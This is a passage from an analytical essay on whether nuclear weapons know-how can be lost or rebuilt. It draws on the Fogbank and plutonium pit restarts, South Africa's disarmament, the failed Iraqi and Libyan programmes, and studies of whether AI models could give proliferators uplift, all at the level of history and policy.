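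MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nuclear weapons can be uninvented only to the extent that they depend on highly specific tacit knowledge. They expected reinvention to be possible but much harder than people commonly think. They also wrote that their research did not rule out the possibility that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

Nuclear weapons could be uninvented on purpose or by accident. To do it on purpose, all the nuclear-armed states would have to disarm, close their laboratories and let the skill lapse, since designers in any one country could otherwise teach the rest. It would happen by accident if a state that meant to stay armed stopped testing or producing weapons and its experienced staff retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on nuclear testing alone might cause some of this loss of skill.

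Nearly all the evidence about lost weapons skills comes from states that lost them by accident, and it is only a rough guide to what would happen after disarmament. Such a state still has old weapons to examine, working laboratories and a budget, so it should relearn a skill more easily than a disarmed state would. But it usually wants to reproduce an old component exactly, without a nuclear test to check the result, which is harder than building a bomb that merely works.

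### Does the skill die with its holders?

The designers' interviews and the programme histories support the claim that weapons work is partly tacit, more strongly for modern warheads than for a first bomb. But the skill need not disappear soon after a country stops practising it. A physicist who finished the ten or so years of training at 37, just before the last American nuclear test in 1992, would be 71 in 2026. Nearly everyone who learned the work from nuclear tests must have retired by now. But a state that disarmed could still call on its former designers for thirty years or more, even if their skills had declined.

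In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi saw that the United States had only a few dozen experienced weapon designers and that their number was shrinking fast. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that the knowledge had not simply vanished, because the designers had never held all of it. Specialists in fields from metallurgy to computing held parts of it and could pass them on even while the number of designers fell. The knowledge also changed form after testing ended. The laboratories came to rely on computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and close inspection of ageing weapons, and younger staff learned their judgement from these. In the mid-2000s the laboratories were confident enough to plan a new warhead that they meant to certify without a nuclear test, although the government never built it. The American programme should have been in serious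 trouble by then if the knowledge had been mainly in the designers' heads.

Sims's point about specialisms is a good one, because the earlier interviews were mostly with designers and computing specialists, who would naturally describe their own judgement as scarce. His point about the change of form is harder to assess, because knowledge can change its form and still get worse. The essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, reports that senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos said the reliability of the weapons rests in the end on expert judgement, and that the new facilities build and test that judgement as nuclear explosions once did. The physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin, both with long experience of the weapons programme, have disputed this. Without a nuclear test, nobody can directly compare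 the new designers' judgement with that of the old ones.

The laboratories also work to prevent the loss. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted much of an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and protects weapons knowledge and teaches it to new staff. Such efforts make accidental uninvention less likely in a state that can pay for them, but they are not evidence of what would happen in a state that had disarmed and wanted the knowledge to fade.

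A disarmed state would still have many of the relevant skills in other industries. Civilian nuclear plants would train people to handle radioactive metals, and aerospace and electronics companies would employ the kinds of specialists that weapons programmes recruit. Machines and software that anyone can buy now do some of the work that once took skill. The first Soviet, French and Chinese teams seem to have needed mostly this general kind of practical experience, so a pause in weapons work would do little to erase it.

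A state that returned to building nuclear weapons after a long pause would also know that they work, as every nuclear state after the first has. To that extent, "reinvention" is the wrong word, because everyone would still know the most important result of the original invention.

### Fogbank

The best-documented case of lost weapons knowledge involves Fogbank, the code name for an American material whose nature is secret. The Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee made it for several types of warhead until about 1989, and the government later dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that runs the American weapons programme, began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed more Fogbank to do so.

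The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make the material. It had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the work had retired or left. The agency had recognised this danger at the start and planned to open a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility during construction, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

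The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. Work in the pilot facility stopped in 2003 when its funding went to other warheads. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. An internal review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

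In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches. It declared an emergency effort, "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead was still delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production process, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some accounts count the substitute twice and give a total of $92 million.

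In the *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said it had met the difficulties expected with any new plant for a complex material, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. It had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008 and described the new product as at least as good as the old.

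*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, helps to explain how both sides could think they were right. The original process had left an impurity in the material that a later step depended on. Nobody had written this down or, it seems, known about it. The new plant purified its materials more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Once the staff found the cause, they specified how much of the impurity the process needed and checked for it in every run.

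Fogbank is a less clear case of tacit knowledge than its fame suggests. The retired workers had probably relied on the crucial fact without knowing it. An experienced worker might have recognised the symptoms sooner, but nobody could have passed on the explanation. The process had worked because purification at the old plant was less thorough. As with the wires in Collins's lasers, people could state the missing detail in a sentence once they knew that it mattered. After losing and recovering the ability to make Fogbank, the United States has a better written account of the process than it had in the 1980s.

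The timing also suggests that relearning was not the main cause of the delay. The NNSA had estimated it would need two years to perfect the process once the plant was running. The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and successful production began in the spring of 2008. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay in the whole programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor planning had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

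Supporters of new warheads and new factories cited Fogbank as proof that the United States could not maintain its old weapons. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, used the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite, that the agency had only needed to give the problem some attention. That understates the difficulty, because Code Blue gave the problem attention and still missed its deadline. But a well-funded programme did recover the lost process about nineteen years after production had stopped.

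The Fogbank case also shows why a country could still build a nuclear weapon after losing the ability to make one of its components. The Navy wanted Fogbank because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests, and the computer models of 2000 could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models had improved enough to make a substitute a serious option. A state building its first bomb has no test record to match, so it would have no reason to reproduce Fogbank.

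Another American restart came in November 2026, when the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that Oak Ridge could again make a specialised alloy for warheads. For two decades the programme had been drawing on a limited stock of old material. Specialists from Livermore and Los Alamos checked the process and the product before production resumed. The announcement does not describe how hard the work was, so it adds a second example of successful recovery but little evidence about what the staff had to relearn.

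### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a modern nuclear weapon. The United States once made up to 2,000 pits a year at a factory in Rocky Flats, Colorado. Production there ended in 1989, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* reports only 29 new pits for the stockpile between then and about 2015. By that time, Congress had ordered the National Nuclear Security Administration to reach 80 a year during 2027.

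The agency will not meet that target with the plants it planned. Since 2018 it has intended to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO judged in January 2023 that restoring production was probably the agency's largest investment in weapons manufacturing so far. Los Alamos made its first pit of full military quality for the new W87-1 warhead in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. The laboratory's director has not disclosed how many it has made since.

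The South Carolina plant is still in early construction. GAO found in February 2026 that the NNSA expected to finish it by September 2035 for over $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building alone.

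Meanwhile the government wants Los Alamos to make plutonium pits faster. In August, Salem (2026) reported in *Williams* that the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, was aiming for 100 pits there by December 2028. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the agency of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that leading scientists think does not exist, in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*. The dispute is partly about how long existing pits will last. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, called for production to resume "expeditiously", but the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports more reassuring findings since then.

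The United States, the richest nuclear-armed state, once made thousands of pits, but it will have taken more than forty years to get back to 80 a year if the South Carolina plant opens in 2035. This delay is weaker evidence for uninvention than it first appears, because the published reasons for it have little to do with forgotten skills. The Congressional Research Service said Los Alamos was limited by floor space and by how much radioactive material the building could safely contain. GAO blamed competing priorities and difficulty buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. For much of the period the government also had no urgent need for new pits, because it was reducing its arsenal.

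Los Alamos never completely stopped working with plutonium, so the United States didn't have to start from nothing. The skills may still have declined a good deal. How much can't be determined from published accounts, because without a building the programme couldn't test what its staff could have done there. The forty years are how long it takes a country to restore a factory in peacetime, under modern safety rules and with other demands on its budget. A government that wanted a handful of weapons in an emergency could accept more risk and a much smaller plant.

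If pits last a very long time, a state could remain armed for decades without making new ones. Its skill in making them could fade while its weapons still worked, and it might discover the loss only when it needed a replacement.

### South Africa

South Africa has come closer than any other country to deliberately uninventing nuclear weapons. The government dismantled its six bombs, closed the plant that had enriched the uranium for them, destroyed most of the design documents and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The highly enriched uranium stayed in the country, under IAEA inspection.

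If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, destroying the documents was the least important part of South Africa's disarmament. The people who had built the bombs were still alive and could have started again without most of those documents. Nearly all of them must have retired by now, and their skill may well be lost. But producing the fissile material was always the largest part of the job, and some of that material remains. A South African government that broke its treaty promises and seized the uranium would probably need less than the eight years its predecessors took to build a first weapon, even with an entirely new staff.

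No later government has tried to rebuild the weapons, so the case can't show how quickly the skill declined, but it does show that a state can stay disarmed for over three decades while keeping part of the means to rearm. The sanctioned and isolated government that wanted the bomb gave way to an elected one that didn't, and this change seems to have done more to keep the country disarmed than any loss of skill. The programme was also simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite it as an example of a state taking short cuts, and its bombs were much less refined than the American warheads their interviews were about.

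### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, but suggested that it might help keep the peace after disarmament. The nuclear-armed states would abolish their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, so a government that broke the agreement could expect its opponents to rearm and retaliate. The threat of rebuilding would then replace finished weapons as the deterrent. Writers call this "weaponless" or "virtual" deterrence.

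In his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found modern deterrence theory, argued that such a world would be dangerous. He imagined a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at very short notice and lists of foreign nuclear plants to attack before their rivals attacked theirs. Any serious crisis would start a race, because the first country with even a few bombs could threaten the others or destroy their factories. A government that did not want to rearm might do so for fear that another had already begun. When both sides have large, well-protected arsenals, by contrast, a few extra weapons give neither much advantage.

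Schelling's worry depends on countries being able to rebuild nuclear weapons quickly. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, questioned whether they could in a 2010 paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research centre. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes his warning that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence" what a country's designers once knew. Ford distinguished several levels of knowledge, and compact warheads for ballistic missiles are especially demanding. Some experts he interviewed thought that a future workforce with no experience of building or testing the current American designs might barely be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably.

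Ford saw this as a weakness in Schell's plan, since a threat to rebuild deters nobody if the rebuilding might fail. *Foreign Policy In Focus* drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same passage, arguing that if nuclear knowledge fades without practice, it is less of an obstacle to abolition than people suppose. Both readings make sense, because Schell's plan requires countries to keep teams in practice so they can rebuild, while uninvention requires those teams' skills to be lost.

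Slow rebuilding would ease the race to rearm that Schelling described only if it were slow for every country and every country knew it. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry and a store of fissile material would have a head start over one without them. Its rivals might also overestimate its skills and rearm in response to a programme that was going badly.

Ford's experts were also talking about modern American designs. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to rearm could coerce its neighbours with a few large, crude bombs carried by aircraft. It would not need a compact missile warhead, or one that lasts thirty years in a submarine. The evidence that lost skill would cause long delays is weakest for crude bombs. A disarmed world could therefore not count on uninvention to prevent a race, though the need to produce or recover fissile material would slow one down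 and give inspectors something to look for.

### Making disarmament hard to reverse

Ritchie (2023) concedes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that no process can guarantee that a disarmed state stays disarmed. A state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, would probably succeed. The practical aim is to make disarmament harder to reverse. Ritchie distinguishes the capacity to rearm, meaning the materials, expertise and facilities to rebuild the weapons, from the intent to rearm, meaning a political decision to do so.

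Ritchie builds on a 2011 study by the British organisation VERTIC, which placed disarmament measures on a scale of how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At the easily reversed end, a state dismantles its weapons but keeps the components and everything else. At the other end, it also gives up all its means of producing weapons. Ritchie extends the scale to limits on civilian enrichment, reprocessing and even nuclear power, then to limits on major conventional weapons, and finally to a change in a society's attitude to military force.

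He argues mainly that a nuclear weapons programme survives only while people fund it, train recruits, repair the factories and persuade politicians that it is worth the money. If that effort stops, the programme begins to deteriorate and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. Drawing on research into how other large technologies decline, he divides what sustains a programme into materials, competencies (which include tacit knowledge), shared meanings and institutions. On this view, disarmament doesn't require every designer's skill to die out, because the loss of factories, budgets and political support would also hinder rearmament.

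This account is more realistic than one based on forgetting alone, and it fits the American restarts well. Fogbank was difficult to recover because the plant, staff and management had all disappeared or weakened at about the same time. Pit production shows that a state may keep much of the knowledge and still take decades to recover if it lacks the buildings and the political urgency. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed.

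The measures that would reduce capacity most are also the hardest to agree on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons both protect the right to peaceful nuclear technology, although the 2017 treaty requires nuclear-armed states that join to eliminate or irreversibly convert their weapons facilities. A disarmed state could therefore keep a civilian enrichment plant under both treaties. Schell's plan would require governments to preserve much more, including weapons teams in regular practice, so disarmament would remain relatively easy to reverse.

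## Has the know-how barrier weakened since the 1960s?

A government that wants a nuclear weapon today can buy, hire or read much that the first nuclear-armed states had to work out for themselves. The know-how barrier has fallen most for individual parts of the job, especially enriching uranium. Yet weapons projects that began in 1970 or later took longer than earlier ones, and most failed. This seems to be mainly because well-run, technically strong states had mostly stopped trying, and the governments still trying struggled to manage large projects of any kind. AI may now supply some of the missing expertise, but it would probably help those governments less than it would help competent ones.

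### Skill that became equipment

There were good reasons to expect bomb-building to get easier. At wartime Los Alamos, groups of people spent weeks on arithmetic that a cheap computer can now do almost at once. Companies now sell better machine tools and electronics than the Manhattan Project had. From the 1950s, under "Atoms for Peace" policies, Western governments opened their civilian nuclear laboratories to scientists from developing countries. Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that most governments starting a weapons project after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years.

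There were also illicit suppliers. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. He took that knowledge to Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold equipment and designs to other countries through a private network.

Dennis describes how tacit knowledge can become part of a product, a process known as black-boxing. His example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to use it. Particle accelerators changed in the same way. A company can now order one from a supplier and doesn't need one of Ernest Lawrence's students to make it work.

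Black-boxing depends on commercial demand, though. Thousands of laboratories wanted PCR, so manufacturers had a reason to spend money on making it easy. Weapons equipment has no comparable legal market, so most of the weapons skills that have been black-boxed are ones that other industries also use, such as computing and precision machining.

Many experts thought know-how was no longer much of a barrier. Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries could produce bombs without much difficulty. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any determined, well-industrialised society could build a bomb in under three years. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, thought a hundred million dollars would be enough to build one.

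### Later projects did worse

Hymans compared these expectations with the record. He counted seventeen cases in which a government had clearly decided to build a bomb, and measured the time from that decision to a first successful test, usable weapons without a test, or the end of the project.

| State | Project began | Result | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | Bomb | 3 |
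| Soviet Union | 1945 | Bomb | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Bomb | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Bomb | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Bomb | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Bomb | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Bomb | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
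| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided when Hymans wrote | 26 so far |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the ten begun since. Hymans puts the average time to success at about seven years for the first group and 17 for the second, close to the 7.6 and 17.3 years calculated from the individual durations. Some of his dates are debatable. He ends North Korea's project in 2009 because he regards the 2006 test as a failure, and he ends Israel's six years after the usual date of 1967. Using the earlier dates for both countries lowers the averages to 6.7 and 16.3 years, which doesn't affect the argument.

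The later average is still a poor guide to how long a project takes, because it combines South Africa's five years with North Korea's 29. The fall in the success rate is more reliable, and Iran still had no bomb at the start of 2026. But a government can abandon a project for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil's leaders had less need of a bomb as their country became more secure. Iraq and Libya are more useful cases because researchers have been able to study what went wrong inside both projects.

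### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had foreign equipment and four decades of published science, and it spent roughly a billion dollars on its nuclear weapons project during the 1980s. The weapons analyst David Albright said at the Wilson Center that a German company, H+H Metalform, became a key supplier of Iraq's centrifuge work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found large, well-stocked secret plants that foreign intelligence had missed, and many experts concluded that Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb.

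Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that Iraq's plants had made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium and none that was highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called the project "a spectacular failure". Foreign agencies had partly misjudged it because they expected Iraq to start where other states had left off. Dennis recounts that Iraqi scientists had instead gone back to an enrichment method the Americans used in the Second World War.

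Iraq may have had enough scientists but too few technical staff. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it had the scientists it needed, citing Jafar Dhia Jafar, a director of the programme who had trained as a physicist in Birmingham. Gaurav Kampani, another of the roundtable's reviewers, pointed to serious gaps in technical manpower and a weak industrial base. Los Alamos had also started with excellent physicists and far too few engineers.

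Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the project through documents and interviews with former officials and scientists. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer 2016) describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays and were not always sure what they were supposed to be doing. They joked that their field was "unclear physics". In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. Eventually they blamed another agency, led by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons project.

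Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. She thinks it would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that an undisturbed programme might have produced a bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. He argues that Saddam had more or less given up on his scientists, since he went to war without waiting for them to finish and then kept them in their plants as human shields against American bombing.

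The best evidence about know-how comes from the emergency effort that followed the invasion. Iraq tried to build a single bomb within months from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for its research reactors. Having this uranium should have let it skip the hardest part of the work, but Hymans reports that the scientists ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. The effort was short and took place under the threat of war, but it suggests that Iraq lacked more than fissile material.

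### Libya and the Khan network

Libya's project lasted 33 years, and Braut-Hegghammer found that it never came close to building a bomb. The country had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who failed to turn up for work. It hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian, and some went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977. Staff spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges, without success. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory instruments broke down and nobody could repair them. Sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. According to The New York Review of Books, when the IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, no one came to the lectures. Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar at VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, that Libyan officials nevertheless believed at one point that they were only five years from a bomb.

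In 1997 Libya tried to avoid these problems by buying a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, along with blueprints for a bomb, from Khan's network. This was about as close as anyone has come to packaging a weapons programme so that a buyer could use it without understanding how it works, but the Libyans never got the plant to work. When they gave up the project in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

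A laboratory that buys a PCR machine also gets a manual, a repair service and thousands of other users to ask. Khan's customers had little such support, and would have had to assemble, run and repair an entire plant in secret. In Libya, even the electricity supply was unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer writes that technicians left some of the programme's equipment unopened because they feared voltage swings would damage it.

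Libya's case shows that a kit is not enough for a state with hardly any technical staff, but not what a better-organised buyer would have done with the same equipment. Libya also had only six years with it before Gaddafi traded the project for diplomatic recognition. Pakistan did build the bomb, but there Khan could apply his knowledge in person, and the government strongly supported the programme. Iraq provides no evidence either way, because its officials distrusted Khan and turned down his offer.

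### Too much interference or too little control

Hymans attributes the failures to how politicians treated their scientists. He argues that a weapons project runs well when its staff have enough resources, control their own work and believe in the goal. Leaders of states with strong, rule-bound institutions find it hard to overrule experts on technical questions. In what Hymans, following the sociologist Max Weber, calls "neopatrimonial" states, power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler. Leaders there can interfere as they please, and tend to interfere most in the projects they care about most. States that tried to build nuclear weapons after 1970 were more often neopatrimonial than those that tried earlier. He adds that money can't explain the difference, because the states that failed were richer on average when they started than those that succeeded.

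China is Hymans's hardest case, because Mao Zedong's government was known for interfering with experts. He credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his scientists from political campaigns and told them that a manager was their servant. They tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule and two years before the Cultural Revolution, in which the authorities sent many scientists to work on farms. China's nuclear submarine project was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, and it suffered badly.

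The theory does not easily explain the Soviet Union. Fuhrmann notes that Stalin's state was also neopatrimonial, yet it ran the second-fastest project on record. Hymans replies that institutional strength is a matter of degree and that an exceptional manager can make up for weak institutions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever a dictatorship's project succeeds, one can look for a manager who protected it. A Carnegie Endowment review distinguishes the book's modest claim, that good management matters, from the far more ambitious theory built on it.

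Kampani notes that in Iraq, Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blames the authoritarian style of Jafar himself, who insisted on an unproven technique and kept colleagues from sharing information. Hymans answers that political control became suffocating only after Kamil took over in 1987. But Braut-Hegghammer found that the project began to make some progress under Kamil, partly because he ignored Saddam's ban on seeking foreign help.

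Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits Iraq better. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she argues that Saddam and Gaddafi had both weakened their states to concentrate power, Saddam by splitting the government into competing agencies and Gaddafi by dismantling it. As a result, neither could reliably find out what his scientists were doing. On this view, the rulers' inability to tell good work from bad was a bigger problem than their meddling. Kampani observes that secrecy made this worse by keeping out the independent reviewers who would normally catch mistakes.

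Argentina is an extreme case, although its project was for energy, not a bomb. In 1948 President Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, a laboratory on a remote island to produce controlled nuclear fusion. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had succeeded. But Richter had misread his own experiment, and he had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

Researchers also disagree about whether civilian training spreads the bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and to finish them. Hymans thinks badly run projects gain much less from this help and can even be harmed by it. His only clear example is Yugoslavia. Many Yugoslav scientists trained in the West from the 1950s onwards, and large numbers of scientists and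 engineers later left the country for good. When President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few of the people who might have built it were still there. Fuhrmann doubts that many other countries followed this pattern.

### Kemp's case that the barrier has gone

For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

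The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* brought to light a report in which an American contractor judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need help to do so quickly. Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. The success rate of weapons projects fell over the same period.

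Kemp and Hymans studied largely different groups of countries. Kemp's include Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Hymans counted only governments that had decided to build one. If capable states mostly lost interest while less capable ones kept trying, the average project could get worse even as the technology became easier. Kemp allows for this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, where he says that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

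Kemp's account explains why so many countries have latent capability, and why denying them equipment may only delay a competent government. It does less to explain why Libya failed for three decades with a technology supposedly open to nearly everyone. Hymans explains that failure but says little about how long Japan or South Korea would need. The poor record since 1970 is no reassurance about American allies with strong institutions. Michael Chase, also writing in the roundtable, concludes that they are among the states most likely to succeed quickly if they ever decided to build a bomb.

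All of this concerns governments, and specialists continue to disagree about whether a smaller group could make even a crude weapon.

### Can AI replace missing experts?

Large language models could weaken the barrier in a new way. Unlike a PCR machine, which performs one task, a general-purpose model can answer questions across many fields and adapt its advice to the user's problem. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that such models may guide less experienced staff through work that once needed specialists. In their worst case, the most advanced systems could rival whole weapons design teams within a few years. Companies could contribute to this without intending to. They want models that are good at all of science and engineering because those sell, and some of that ability carries over to weapons work.

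Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help a state pursue the bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They gave proliferation a starting score of 20 and detection a score of 50, to reflect the common view that detection is well ahead. The proliferation score then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits set by physics and materials. Its initial doubling time is three years with limited AI progress, 25 months with "disruptive" progress and seven months with "transformative" progress. The detection score rises in occasional jumps, because governments and inspectorates have tended to upgrade detection only after a crisis.

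The gap between the scores determines the chance that a secret attempt is discovered. If λ is the number of attempts per year and d the chance of discovery, the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is R = ∫ λ(1 − d) dt, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). Allison and Herzog set λ at 0.05, or one attempt every twenty years. In some runs they let it rise up to fourfold once the proliferators are far ahead, assuming that more governments would be tempted. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, with either the usual improvements in detection or a large, early investment programme.

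| AI progress | Usual detection | Large early investment | Usual detection, more states tempted | Large early investment, more states tempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection removes nearly all the risk if AI improves slowly, but hardly helps if it improves very fast. In the fast case, Allison and Herzog recommend controls on AI models and efforts to reduce governments' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

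Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and much of the result follows directly from the inputs. With a fixed rate of half an attempt per decade and a minimum 10 per cent chance of discovery, the probability cannot exceed about 36 per cent. The jump from 33 to 76 per cent comes entirely from letting the number of attempts rise, and they acknowledge that they had no precedent for those settings and chose them for plausibility. At the starting scores, the formula also makes discovery practically certain, which is more optimistic than the 90 per cent they take as the inspectors' target.

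More importantly, the model can't show whether AI replaces experts, because Allison and Herzog assume that progress in AI carries over to weapons work and then calculate what would follow. Nothing in the model represents a technician learning to run a plant. The proliferators' score measures their ability to avoid detection, and its growth rates come from general trends such as improvements in computer chips and language models.

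Allison and Herzog summarise the view of the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects governments to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes for the same reasons that earlier equipment disappointed them: complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because it is already everywhere, so most states will have people who are used to working with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone force.

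That answer covers learning to use AI, which is probably easy, but not what the users would have to do next. Good advice might well have helped Libya's technicians with their broken instruments and clogged pipes, but it would not have supplied spare parts, steady power or fissile material, or brought absent colleagues to work. Allison and Herzog agree that materials would limit even a superhuman design aid. A paper design was never the main obstacle, though a current AI model could presumably have saved the Livermore physicists much of their three person-years of reading and calculation.

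AI might help a ruler more with supervising scientists. Kamil reportedly received technical reports that he couldn't understand, and Perón had nobody he trusted to check Richter's claims. Either man could have used a capable model to check the reports, find that a promised breakthrough was never defined, and identify the missing measurements. This would address the weakness that Braut-Hegghammer found in the Iraqi and Libyan dictatorships. But the scientists had good reasons not to supply honest data, and the checks wouldn't work without it.

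Most recent policy work on this subject is about criminals, not governments. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) describes growing discussion of how to stop AI models from giving "uplift", or new abilities, to people who want weapons of mass destruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) came out of workshops that the forum, an association of AI companies, held with VCDNP on threats to civilian nuclear materials and facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) draws on a February 2026 roundtable. Workshops and roundtables collect expert opinion, whereas measuring uplift would take a trial in which similar teams, some with AI and some without, attempted the same harmless but demanding engineering task and had to build something that worked.

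Such a trial would not test the difficulty of running a large organisation in secret for many years, which hampered Iraq and Libya most. States that can already do this would gain the most from expert advice on demand. Today these are mainly states with latent capability that have decided against the bomb, so AI's effect on the number of nuclear-armed states depends heavily on whether they keep to that decision.

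## What slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

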